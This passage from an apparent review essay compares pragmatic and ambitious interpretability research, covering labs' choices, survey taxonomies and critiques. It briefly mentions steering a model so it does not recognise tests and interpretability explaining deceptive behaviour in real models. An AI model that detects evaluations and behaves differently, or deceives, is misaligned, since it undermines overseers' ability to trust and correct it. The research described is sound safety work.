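| Unit | Solving a particular problem | Understanding the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it doesn't recognise tests | Explaining the geometry of a network's representations mathematically |
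| Features or components and their connections | Switching off gender features in a biased classifier, as Marks and colleagues did | Reverse-engineering a network into circuits |

Gao lists theories about the geometry of representations among the promising directions for ambitious work, so even he doesn't limit such work to circuits.

People confuse the two questions because their answers often go together. Concept vectors take little work, so researchers who try simple methods first often end up using them. Researchers who want to understand everything usually start from the parts, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes ambitious interpretability as "a full bottom-up understanding".

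How much the evidence counts depends on the goal. If the goal is to detect harmful requests, a linear probe that outperforms a sparse autoencoder is the better tool. For understanding the network, the probe's better performance matters less than how much the autoencoder leaves unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list therefore weakens the claim that mechanistic work is already useful for safety more than it weakens Gao's long-term bet, though that bet would also eventually lose its appeal if it never produced anything useful.

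### The labels in 2026

Surveys have already adopted the terms of December 2025. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six "research orientations" and cite Nanda's team and Gao for the first two, pragmatic and ambitious. Developmental researchers study how a network's structure forms during training, and those working on "interpretability across time" want to predict and change, during training, how a model turns out. The introspective orientation has models explain themselves, and the automated one uses software to do the analysis. Top-down and bottom-up aren't among the six. The survey lists representation engineering as one of many sets of methods that researchers of different orientations can use.

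Only some of the six categories are goals. Automation, for instance, is a way of doing the work, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that research on training can be pragmatic or ambitious. They also suggest that models designed to be interpretable, like Gao's, make the first two categories harder to separate.

The term "mechanistic" has expanded to include linear artificial tomography, Zou and colleagues' procedure for reading concepts such as honesty, which they had contrasted with mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) lists it among the field's tools, alongside sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery. The older contrast remains in studies that borrow directly from *Representation Engineering*, such as Shou and Guan's work on jealousy.

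The laboratories' choices don't follow the labels closely either. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of sparse autoencoders, about three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision. The release is fairly consistent with that vision, because Nanda's team still considers autoencoders useful for discovery. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, has a different goal from those in the two December posts. Its *Intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how a model trains, so that developers can shape what it learns.

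Hendrycks took Nanda's change of direction as confirmation of what he had said for years. He thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, which he said most people don't do, called the outcome entirely foreseeable, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Nanda's team agrees that complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, but disagrees that the research has yielded almost nothing. The team credits interpretability with finding that models plan ahead and with helping to explain deceptive behaviour in real models.

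Critics have also begun to attack the pragmatic side. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to methods that may be unfaithful to what the model computes, whereas Hendrycks had argued that mechanistic explanations were not useful enough.
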